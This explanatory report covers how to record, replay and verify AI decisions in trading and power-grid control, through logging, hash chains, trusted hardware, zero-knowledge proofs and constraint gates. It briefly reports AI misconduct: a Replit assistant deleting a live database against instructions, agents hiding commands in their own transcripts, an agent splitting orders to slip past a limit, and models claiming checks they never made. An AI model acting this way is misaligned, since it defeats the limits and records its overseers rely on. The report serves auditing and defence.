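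In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame models' inconsistent answers on the parts of a calculation finishing in an unpredictable order. The company, a US AI developer, repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, and the results were identical to the last bit.

The company traced the inconsistency to how busy the server was. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software splits the sums according to the batch's size. The rounding in the fund's computation therefore depends on how many other customers were using the server at the time. To repeat the computation exactly, the fund would need a record of their traffic, which it cannot get.

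To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Random sampling was turned off, so the model always took the most probable token. It still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

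Rounding changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost tied, which is rare. But when it does happen, the model continues from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

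Decisions are more stable than the text around them. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. For one model, varying the load changed the wording of 790 solutions but the final answers to only 33 problems (2.5%). For Llama 3.1 70B, it changed the wording of 484 solutions and the final answers to 16 problems.

A trading decision may be less stable than the answer to a mathematics problem, because the problem has one right answer, while an agent can rate selling and holding almost equally. If an investigator reruns the share sale and the agent keeps the shares, the saved inputs might be incomplete, or a difference in rounding might have changed the decision. Running the agent 100 times would show how often it sells, but not which computation led to the sale that morning.

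The feeder controller handles one set of readings at a time, so there is no batch to vary. Given the same readings, the same code on the same chip produces the same command.

### The price of exact repeats

The fix is to split every sum the same way, however busy the server is. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly because it could no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the fix. Improving one component cut the 55 seconds to 42.

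Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a mode with repeatable outputs for SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models. The mode was about 34% slower on average. Users could also set a seed for each request, so that answers repeated even with randomness switched on. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

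The slowdown affects every request in the batch, even if only one customer wants repeatable output. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, and making one of them repeatable cut the speed of the whole group from 931 tokens a second to about 415. They instead propose generating text at full speed and then recomputing it in fixed-size blocks. If a token differs, the software goes back to that point and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need to be repeatable skip the recomputation. A fund could therefore use this method only for decisions to trade. *BlockLock* (2026) describes another selective method, which fixes the shape of the computation only for the request that needs to be repeatable.

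Xin and colleagues have since removed most of the slowdown. They found the few values through which batch size affects the choice of method, and fixed them in advance. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than the ordinary software, while the repeatable modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, took 1.7 to 10 times as long. A slowdown as small as Xin's is no longer a good reason for a trading firm that runs its own model to do without replay.

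Keeping the equipment may be the bigger burden. Xin and colleagues' results repeat only with the same model, settings and arrangement of chips. European investment firms must keep records of their orders for at least five years, and a firm would need a working, matching machine to replay a five-year-old decision exactly.

A firm also can't assume that a "deterministic" setting will produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang in two configurations each, varying the batch and other conditions that change on a working server. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, all four failed some comparisons in every category. To pass, the scores behind each token had to match to the last bit. Many of the mismatches would not have changed a word of the output,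 but they would make an exact replay fail.

Qin and colleagues then built their own program, with a machine-checked proof that batching and memory management can't change the scores. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than the ordinary software. The proof assumes that the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, works correctly.

An investigator who has the full text but can't replay the run could recover approximate activations by feeding the text back into the model in a single pass. When Xin and colleagues used training software to recompute the probabilities of text generated by an ordinary server, the probabilities matched exactly for between 1% and 48% of the tokens. Most rounding differences are tiny, so the approximate values might be good enough to study, but they don't prove what the machine computed at the time.

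### What the customer of a hosted model can't save

Many agents send their text to a model on a provider's servers. A fund using such an agent could save everything the agent sent, every tool result and every answer from the model. The fund couldn't save the model's weights, control the batching or choose the software that runs the model.

The provider can also change the model without telling its customers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a well-known test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time at first but only 51% three months later, and customers had no public list of what had changed. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, but customers can no longer run a version once the provider retires it. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a code that identified the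 server's configuration, but it promised only to make its best effort to repeat an answer.

Much of the model's reasoning may be missing too. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving customers summaries of their newest models' chains of thought instead of the raw text. This affects replay as well as explanation, because the model reads the raw text as it writes the order, and without that text the fund can't reconstruct the input to this last step. OpenAI and Anthropic could also return an encrypted copy for the customer to send back with its next request. A fund could keep that copy as evidence, but would need the provider's help to read it.

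A firm that runs a model with published weights can save every item in the replay record, including the whole chain of thought, but it has to run its own machines and may have to accept a less capable model. Owning the model isn't enough if nobody keeps it available, as the Hugging Face investigation showed when OpenAI closed its internal model even to its own researchers.

### What reviewers can recover from ordinary logs

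Most firms will start with the logs their agent software already produces. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) tried to measure how much of a decision a reviewer could reconstruct from such logs. He took one example log for each of six common toolkits: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use, OpenAI's agent toolkit, Google's Vertex Agent Engine and the Model Context Protocol. His software checked each log for seven kinds of information and classed each kind as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, missing, or hidden from outside view.

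| Information | In the share sale | Fully recoverable in |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Sell 5,000 shares at $40 | 6 of 6 toolkits |
| The inputs | The holdings, the price and the articles | 5, and partly in the sixth |
| Who was responsible | The fund that runs the agent | 5 |
| What the agent was allowed to do | Trade shares in this account | 5 |
| The policy that applied | Maximum order value, rule version 4 | 3 |
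| The state afterwards | The fund's holdings after the sale | 3, and partly in a fourth |
| The reasoning | Why the agent sold | 0 |

When partial recovery earned half marks, the Amazon and OpenAI examples scored 86%, and the Vertex and Model Context Protocol examples scored 43%. Solozobov also applied the method to public reports of an incident in July 2025, when an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to make such changes. A reviewer could identify the deletion and who was responsible, but not which policy applied or what the assistant had permission to do.

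This is weak evidence for comparing the toolkits. The logs were handmade demonstrations with invented contents that came with Solozobov's own software, and no second person checked the classifications. The policy score depended on whether the example log happened to include a policy. The Amazon log passed because it contained the rule name "refund-policy-v3", and a developer could add a similar line in any of the other toolkits.

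The zero for reasoning applies only to these examples. A developer who has access to the chain of thought can save it, as OpenAI had done for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a reviewer would then have the agent's stated reasons. The more useful finding is that a log can record an action perfectly and omit the rule that was supposed to govern it. A firm can easily add the rule to the log if it notices the omission before something goes wrong.

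### Linking the records together

Even a complete log is awkward to use if the article, the prompt and the order are in separate files. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common structure for linking them. The structure extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. PROV's three basic types of record are entities (pieces of data), activities (things that happened) and agents (the people or software responsible).

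PROV-AGENT adds types for AI agents, tool runs and calls to a model. The record of each model call links to the prompt it used, the response it generated and a description of the model, including its name, provider and settings. Each tool run links to its inputs and outputs, to the agent responsible, and to any model calls that informed it. Other records show which computer did the work and how heavily loaded it was. For the share sale, a reviewer could start at the order and follow the links back:

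order ← order tool ← model call ← prompt ← article ← news tool

If the article about the lawsuit turned out to be fake, the fund could also follow the links forward to find every order that came from a prompt containing it. With a plain log, someone would have to search for the article's text and work out what happened next in each case.

Souza and colleagues designed the structure with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. For each layer of the part, sensors send readings to a physics simulation, another program scores the possible settings for the next layer, and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next, over up to thousands of layers, so one mistake can affect the rest of the part. The researchers showed how to trace a bad choice back to its prompt and sensor data and forward to the later layers. They used an imitation of the process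 because the live link between the printer and the simulation wasn't finished, and they didn't report how much the recording slowed the process.

One example query for the "reasoning behind the decision" retrieves the model's response and the scores it was given. The link from the article to the order doesn't show that the article affected the order.

### Recording decisions made in microseconds

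A trading program that reacts within a few microseconds can't wait for a disk, because storing one record may take longer than making the trade. Instead, the program copies the raw numbers into a reserved area of memory, which takes well under a microsecond, and a separate processor core moves them to disk. It also saves time by writing a short code for each type of event, which other software later turns into readable text.

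A firm can also record without involving the program. A splitter on the network cable copies every message going in or out to a separate machine, which timestamps it. This adds almost no delay, but it doesn't capture what the program computes between receiving a message and sending one.

A firm can record only the inputs to each decision and recompute the intermediate steps later by replaying them. If a learned controller with two layers of 256 units made 100,000 decisions a second, its activations would take up nearly 5 TB over a trading day of six and a half hours, while ten input numbers for each decision would take up only about 94 GB. For replay to work, the program has to number its inputs in the order it handled them, because prices from two exchanges can arrive almost simultaneously and the network recorder may log them in a different order.

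The memory area can fill up when messages arrive faster than the disk can store them. This is most likely during market turmoil, when the records matter most. The firm has to decide in advance whether the program should then wait and trade late, or continue and lose records. If the records are numbered in sequence, a reviewer can at least see how many are missing.

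## Can an outsider check that the record is genuine and complete?

The firm under investigation usually keeps the log. In the invented example, if clients complained about the fund's share sale, the fund's own staff would hold the news articles, the agent's paragraph about the lawsuit and the check against the $250,000 limit. They could edit any of these before handing them over. Ordinary cryptography makes later edits easy to detect, and newer methods can prove that a particular program or model produced an output. Showing that the firm recorded everything it did is much harder.

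*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who run AI agents have already abused their position. Some developers posed as their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Others allegedly altered an agent's output to advertise a digital token or approve salary payments.

### Detecting changes to a log

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

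Suppose the fund's log of the share sale has four entries:

1. 09:31:04, three articles received
2. 09:31:40, model wrote a paragraph about the lawsuit
3. 09:31:51, order value $200,000 checked against $250,000, passed
4. 09:31:52, order sent: sell 5,000 at $40

In a hash chain, each hash covers an entry and the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

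h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

h₄ = H(entry 4, h₃)

If someone later changes the limit in entry 3, h₃ no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will notice. But the fund could change entry 3, recalculate h₃ and h₄, and hand over a chain with no visible fault. The auditor therefore needs a copy of h₄ from before the edit, stored somewhere the fund doesn't control. The fund could send h₄ to a timestamping service or publish it on a public blockchain, which engineers call anchoring. This doesn't reveal the fund's strategy, because nobody can work backwards from h₄ to the trades.

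A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one entry without seeing the others. It combines the hashes in pairs:

a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)

left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

The fund publishes only the root. To prove that entry 3 was in the log, it gives the auditor entry 3 and the hashes d and left. The auditor calculates c, then right, then the root, and checks that it matches the published one. For a log of a million entries, the fund would supply only 20 hashes. This suits a trading firm that has to justify one order and wants to keep the rest secret.

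| What the fund does after publishing the root | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes entry 3 and leaves the hashes alone | The hash of entry 3 doesn't match |
| Changes entry 3 and recalculates every hash | The log is consistent, but its root differs from the published one |
| Deletes entry 2 and recalculates every hash | Again, the root differs |

The published root covers only the entries that existed, so an auditor can't use it to detect an event the fund never logged. Numbering the entries helps if the software had already numbered the missing event. Otherwise the auditor needs somebody else's records. The exchange also records the order, so the fund can't hide the sale. But suppose the agent ran five times that morning and recommended keeping the shares the first four times, and the fund logged only the fifth run. Every entry would be true, and perhaps nobody outside the fund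 could tell that anything was missing.

Whether the record is genuine also depends on which program writes the entries. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised their commands in their own transcripts, and a hash chain would have preserved the disguised versions. To prevent this, the operator has to put the recorder where the agent can't reach it.

### A draft format for trading logs

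*A SCITT Profile for Verifiable Audit Trails in Algorithmic Trading* (Kamimura, 2026) combines these techniques in a format called the VeritasChain Protocol. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and the current version, from July 2026, expires in January 2027.

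Under the draft, a trading system signs each event and sends it to a log service. The service checks the signature, time and sequence number, adds the event to a Merkle tree, and returns a receipt. The draft requires signatures and the tree, but makes anchoring the tree's root with an outside party optional. A certification scheme defined by Kamimura's organisation does require anchoring, at least daily, hourly or every minute depending on the level. If a firm ran its own log service and anchored it hourly, it could rewrite up to an hour of events before publishing the root, which is longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost $460 million.

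Kamimura acknowledges that the protocol can't guarantee completeness. Besides sequence numbers, it has "heartbeat" events, which a system sends at regular intervals so that a long gap in the record is noticeable. But a firm could hide a single decision while still sending heartbeats.

The draft also tries to reconcile permanent logs with privacy law. The firm encrypts personal data before hashing it, and destroys the key if the person has a right to erasure. The hashes remain valid, but nobody can read the data again. Kamimura warns that this could conflict with rules that require a firm to reproduce its original records.

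A sample event in the draft lists "decision factors" for an order to buy Apple shares, including a spike in trading volume, and a confidence score of 0.87. The firm's software fills in these fields, and the signature proves only that the firm wrote them. The same sample gives the time in two formats that differ by almost exactly a year (March 2026 and March 2025). The log service's time check should catch this mistake, but hashing and signing would preserve it.

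### Proving which program ran

To show that the entries were correct when they were written, a firm has to prove what its software computed. One way is to run the software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The processor hashes the program's code as it loads, then runs it in memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor also signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of the code the firm claims to have used. The program can then sign its outputs from inside the protected area.

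The outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design, and Grigor and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes extract the keys. But they estimate that a model running inside such an environment takes only 1 to 1.3 times as long as usual.

Wenzel, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Workflow for Full Traceability of AI Decisions*, use this hardware to produce what they call a Decision Bill of Materials, after the parts lists that manufacturers keep. They claim the first running workflow for "tamper-proof, verifiable and exhaustive traces of AI decisions". It produces two kinds of signed record:

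| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Training | A summary of the data and exactly which samples the developers used for training and testing, the model's design, the training settings, the test results, hardware and software versions, and a hash of the finished model |
| Inference, one for each decision | The input and how the software prepared it, the model's raw output and intermediate activations, the decision threshold, the answer, the time, and a hash of the training record |

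A separate key service, which also runs in a protected environment, can create the signing key and release it only to the protected program. The people who train or run the model never see the key. If an attacker swapped the model after training, the replacement would therefore fail the signature check. The check would not detect bad samples slipped into the training data, although the record would help an investigator find them later.

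Wenzel and colleagues demonstrated the workflow with an app that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Their 8,468 labelled photographs included 5,573 of poisonous species. The app uses an existing image model, CLIP, to score features such as cap colour, and a small trained network turns the scores into an answer.

Training in the protected environment took 157 times as long as in an ordinary software container, and 325 times as long as directly on the machine. Starting Python and loading libraries and data took up almost 99% of the protected run, because the system had to decrypt each library and leave the protected area for every file operation. A service that stayed running would do this only once. Wenzel and colleagues measured only a small variant that learns from a table of mushroom features, because they had no graphics chips with a protected mode and the many image files caused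 problems with the encryption. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how long a single decision would take, or to the slowdown for larger models.

The record may also be incomplete. The script that trains the model also writes the training record, so whoever supplies the script decides what the record includes. The hardware proves that the script ran unaltered, but an outsider would have to read the script to find out what it leaves out. Saving the intermediate activations for every decision would be impractical with a large language model. An operator could also make some decisions outside the workflow. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that regulators could require applications to send records to a central authority from time to time, which would make bypassing the workflow riskier.

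### Proving the arithmetic

With a zero-knowledge proof, the outsider doesn't have to trust a chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual steps. The firm running the model first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint (such as a Merkle root) that fixes them without revealing them. It then writes the model's computation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. Finally, it convinces a checker that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations, without disclosing those values.

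Many of these equations are long sums, and firms can prove them with a method called sumcheck. As a toy example, suppose a firm claims that 2, 3, 4 and 11 add up to 20. It writes the four numbers as the values of one formula, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1:

f(x, y) = 2 + 2x + y + 6xy

1. The firm adds up the two values of y and sends the result, 5 + 10x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 5 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 20.
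2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 3, which gives 35.
3. The firm sends f(3, y) = 8 + 19y. The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 8 and 27, and confirms that they add up to 35.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 5, which gives 103, and uses the commitment to confirm that f(3, 5) really is 103.

If the firm had claimed 21, it would have had to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value. The firm would then need another false line in step 3, and the last value wouldn't match the commitment. For four numbers, this check takes more work than adding them up, but for a billion numbers it needs only 30 rounds. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime and add random masks to hide the values.

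The firm needs far more computation to generate a proof than the checker needs to verify it, and until recently this ruled the proofs out for language models. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical, citing one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. A year later, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip. The proof took about 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents at rental prices. A run of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds to prove and cost 28 cents. At these prices, proving a 10,000-token decision behind a $200,000 order would cost the fund less than 28 cents. The fund could also trade first and generate the proof afterwards.

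However, the fund would have to use a special version of the model, because Solberg's proof covers one that calculates only in whole numbers. That version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, two similar models scored within 1.7 points of their originals.

The proof also isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. An auditor with those weights and a suitable chip could instead replay the 4,096-token run in about two seconds. The proof is more useful to someone without the chip, who can check it in 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

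Hiding the weights is possible but takes more computation. Anthropic's FlashProve hides them for a Llama 4 model with about 400 billion weights. *Maverick* (2026) cites 58.8 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip, to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to check the proof. Based on the figures in Solberg's comparison, the time falls to about nine seconds per prompt in batches of 24. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model, but it comes from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

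Some researchers save time by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to the results of all 163 chunks of a 70-billion-weight model's computation before learning which ones it must prove. It then proves three random chunks and two designated ones. This took 1,259 seconds with a context of only eight tokens. If the prover cheated in just one chunk outside the designated two, the random samples would catch it about 2% of the time. That risk might deter a provider from cheating on every request, but passing the check is weak evidence that the record of one disputed trade is genuine.

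*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) extends this idea. The provider puts all the activations into a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model, and reveals a few of them on request. A full zero-knowledge proof for the same model took 388 seconds, but it gives a much stronger guarantee.

Decisions by small learned controllers are easier to prove. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof for a network of about 250,000 weights in 14 seconds on a laptop. The feeder controller has about a fiftieth as many weights, so its proofs should be quicker, though probably not 50 times quicker because some of the work is the same for any network. The utility could save the readings and prove only the decisions that somebody disputes. If the regulator may see the weights, replaying those decisions is simpler than proving them.

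### Proving what a hosted model replied

Many agents use a model on someone else's servers, so the fund can't produce either kind of proof unless the provider helps. The fund and the provider both hold the keys that encrypt their messages, so after the session the fund could invent a reply and encrypt it to look as if the provider had sent it.

A notarised web session prevents this by splitting the fund's keys between the fund and a third party, the notary. The two have to cooperate to exchange messages with the server, but only the fund can read them. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The fund can later reveal parts of the transcript while keeping its passwords and private instructions hidden. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

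A faster alternative is a trusted proxy, a program in a trusted execution environment that passes messages between the fund and the server and certifies a copy of them. The proxy handles the messages in readable form, so the fund has to trust the hardware to keep them secret.

Grigor and colleagues used both in VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. VeriTrade fetches prices and prediction-market data through a trusted proxy and asks Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for decisions in notarised sessions. A public document describes the agent, including the model, the notary's key and hashes of the code that writes each request and reads each reply. Anyone can then check that the person running VeriTrade used the declared code and traded on the model's reply. The check would fail if, for example, that person added "buy my token" to the prompt.

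They also timed both methods with five hosted models. A long conversation is slower to notarise because the agent sends the whole history again with each message:

| Model | Direct call | Trusted proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05× | 1.51× | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09× | 1.37× | 3.67× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02× | 1.16× | 1.93× |
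| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00× | 1.77× | 7.89× |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18× | 1.77× | 6.70× |

The proxy added at most about 20% to the time a call took. Notarised calls took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as direct ones at first, and 1.9 to 7.9 times as long by the 32nd message. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times, but four of the five models exceeded that by the end. Summarising older messages would limit the overhead. In VeriTrade, a decision took 5.8 seconds with notarisation and 4.2 seconds through the proxy, which hardly matters to an agent that trades occasionally.

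VeriTrade's bigger weakness is that it depends on the model provider being honest. A notarised session proves that Anthropic's server sent a reply, but not which model wrote it. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models can't check whether the provider ran the advertised model or added a hidden prompt. Grigor and colleagues exclude from their guarantees any provider that is dishonest or colludes with the person running the agent.

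They also acknowledge that an agent's operator can withhold outputs or present an old proof as new. VeriTrade's operator could ask for a decision five times and submit only the answer he liked, with a valid proof. This is the same problem as the missing log entry, and none of the three methods solves it alone.

| Method | Whom the outsider has to trust | Time compared with an ordinary run | A deception that could still pass |
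|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker and designers | 1 to 1.3 times, after start-up | Giving the agent a fake news article |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, and whoever confirms that the commitment is to the right model | Roughly 50 times for the newest system, which doesn't hide the weights | Rewording the prompt until the model recommends selling, then proving only that run |
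| Notarised web session | The notary and the model provider | 1.2 to 7.9 times | The provider substituting a cheaper model |

### Genuine records of bad decisions

Proof of execution can't show whether a decision was sound or why the system made it. If the utility could prove that the feeder controller turned the recorded readings into the command to raise the voltage, that would settle whether someone had tampered with the controller, which could matter a great deal if the utility and its supplier blamed each other. But the proof would be just as valid if the temperature sensor had been stuck. Similarly, the mushroom app could produce a validly signed record of calling a deadly mushroom edible.

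## Can every constraint check be traced and enforced?

A firm can trace and enforce a limit, such as a maximum order value or a voltage range, if it can write the limit as a calculation on data it has. The check is then a small fixed-rule program, and a reviewer can repeat it years later even if nobody can explain why the model proposed the action. But checks cover only the limits that somebody thought to write down, and if a limit or a reading is wrong, the result will be wrong even though the record looks in order.

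### Checking and claiming to have checked

Before selling the shares, the fund's agent might write "I have confirmed that this order is below the $250,000 limit." A reader can't tell whether the model multiplied 5,000 by $40 and compared the result with the limit, or wrote the sentence because text of this kind usually includes one. The sentence also wouldn't have stopped an order for $2 million.

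A gate is separate software between the agent and the broker. It calculates the order's value, compares it with the limit, and forwards or rejects the order. Its record is dependable only if the agent can't bypass it, so the fund should give the broker's password to the gate and not to the agent. The gate also has to calculate the value from the order it will send. If it copies a line such as "order value: $200,000" from the agent's request, the model is still doing the arithmetic. For the same reason, the gate should fetch prices and holdings itself.

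Some developers have a second language model review the first one's actions. This can catch problems that no rule covers, but the second model's verdict is also model output, so someone would have to explain it too.

### What trading rules require

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires US brokers to run checks of this kind. The SEC fined Knight Capital under the same rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it both to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that let customers do so through them.

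The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires controls that reject an order if it would take the customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. Other controls must reject orders whose price or size is out of range, "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must also block orders for shares that a customer is not allowed to trade and keep unauthorised people out of the system.

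These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's agent can't switch them off. The broker can hand over some regulatory checks, but not the financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker. According to National Law Review, SEC staff said this customer must be better placed to run the checks and must not be trading for its own account. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

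The rule lets each broker choose its own thresholds. It requires the broker to keep a written description of the controls and records of its annual reviews, but it doesn't mention a log of each check. A broker could therefore comply with this rule and still be unable to show which values it tested for a particular order.

The EU's rules are more specific about the checks. A 2017 regulation under MiFID II requires firms that trade by algorithm to set price collars (bands outside which the system blocks an order), maximum order values and volumes, and a maximum number of messages. As soon as a firm sends an order, it must count it towards these limits. Once a strategy has repeated a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring must raise alerts within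 five seconds.

### The check record for the share sale

The fund in the invented example can apply its own limits before the broker applies any. Suppose it has three: the $250,000 maximum for an order, a price band of 5% either side of the last trade, and a position limit that keeps its holding in any one company between zero and 20,000 shares. It owns 12,000 shares of the company in the news, and the last trade was at $40.20. The check record would look like this:

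| Check | Limit and rule version | Values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | At most $250,000, version 4 | 5,000 × $40 = $200,000 | Passed |
| Price band | Within 5% of the last trade, version 2 | $40.00 against $38.19 to $42.21 | Passed |
| Position | 0 to 20,000 shares, version 7 | 12,000 − 5,000 = 7,000 | Passed, order released at 09:31:52 |

A reviewer can redo these calculations with a calculator. The last price and the holding came from outside the gate, so the record should also show where and when the gate got them. An old figure could let an order pass a check it should fail. For example, if the fund already had an order waiting to sell 8,000 of the same shares, the correct sum would be 12,000 − 8,000 − 5,000 = −1,000, and the fund would be selling 1,000 shares it didn't own.

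### Six permitted orders and a broken limit

Suppose the fund's managers have also decided that the agent may trade at most $1 million a day, but nobody has added this limit to the gate. The agent sells $200,000 of shares in each of six companies:

| Order | Value | Check against $250,000 | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | Passed | $200,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | Passed | $400,000 |
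| 3 | $200,000 | Passed | $600,000 |
| 4 | $200,000 | Passed | $800,000 |
| 5 | $200,000 | Passed | $1,000,000 |
| 6 | $200,000 | Passed | $1,200,000 |

Every entry in the check record is correct, and the fund has broken its own limit by $200,000. The position limits don't catch this either, because each sale is in a different company. The gate tested each order's value V on its own:

V₁ ≤ 250,000, V₂ ≤ 250,000, … V₆ ≤ 250,000

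The managers' limit was on the sum:

V₁ + V₂ + … + V₆ ≤ 1,000,000

An agent could get around the limit without intending to. If the gate rejects a $400,000 order and returns the reason, splitting the order in two is a natural next step, and both halves pass.

The gate can fix this by keeping a running total and testing each order against what remains of the limit. It must add each order to the total before checking the next one. Otherwise, two copies of the gate could both read a total of $800,000 and each release a $200,000 order, taking the fund to $1.2 million even though each check looked correct. The broker's thresholds apply to totals, but they protect the broker's credit and may be far above $1 million. If the fund uses two brokers, each may see only $600,000 of trades, so only the fund can check the whole sum.

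Power grids present the same difficulty. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), on controlling a local grid with unevenly loaded phases, argues that correcting each action independently isn't enough to keep voltages within limits, so actions must be assessed jointly. But its gate is a trained classifier, so the check record would contain a model's judgement that a set of actions looked safe. A reviewer could rerun the classifier but couldn't reproduce its judgement by applying a written limit.

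### Replacing a forbidden command with a safer one

A trading gate usually rejects a bad order without replacing it. In a control system, doing nothing can also cause damage, so engineers often use a safety filter that replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one.

In the feeder example, the controller had raised the voltage to 1.03 at the near end of the line and 0.98 at the far end. Suppose it now proposes a further rise of 0.03. Writing p for the proposed change, a for the change the filter sends, and v₁ and v₂ for the voltages at the two ends, the filter solves this problem:

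minimise (a − p)²

subject to 0.95 ≤ v₁ + a ≤ 1.05 and 0.95 ≤ v₂ + a ≤ 1.05

The filter sends the value closest to the proposal that keeps both ends within range. A rise of 0.03 would take the near end to 1.06, above the 1.05 limit. The largest permitted rise is 1.05 − 1.03 = 0.02, so the filter sends 0.02.

This assumes the filter predicts the voltage perfectly. If the prediction could be off by up to 0.01, the filter must leave that much room, so the largest safe rise is 1.05 − 0.01 − 1.03 = 0.01.

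A control barrier function is a more general way to write such a limit. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. Here, h = 1.05 − v₁, the margin below the upper limit. They then require that

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), where γ is more than 0 and at most 1

Each step may use at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin, so a margin that starts positive can never become negative, provided the predictions are right. With γ = 1, this is the earlier plain limit, and the controller may use the whole 0.02. With γ = 0.25, it may raise the voltage by only 0.005 and must approach the limit gradually, which is useful for equipment that can't stop instantly. For a quantity that changes continuously, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant that sets how fast the margin may shrink.

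The filter's record would include the proposal (0.03), the predicted voltage (1.06), the limit (1.05), the allowance for error (0.01) and the command sent (0.01). This explains more than a check record usually does. Any proposal above 0.01 would have led to the same command, so the filter determined the size of the rise. It is still unknown why the controller proposed raising the voltage at all.

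### Do filters work on a simulated grid?

Many developers instead train a controller to respect limits by deducting points when it breaks them. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes how hard it is to choose the size of the deduction. The controller keeps breaking the limits if the deduction is too small and becomes overcautious if it is too large. Either way, the limit only influences the controller's weights, so there is no separate check to record.

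Some controllers trained for safety do well on average. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports monthly voltage violation ratios of 0.015 to 0.043 in a simulated network without intervention, and below 0.005 with its controller. A utility still needs to know what happens when violations do occur.

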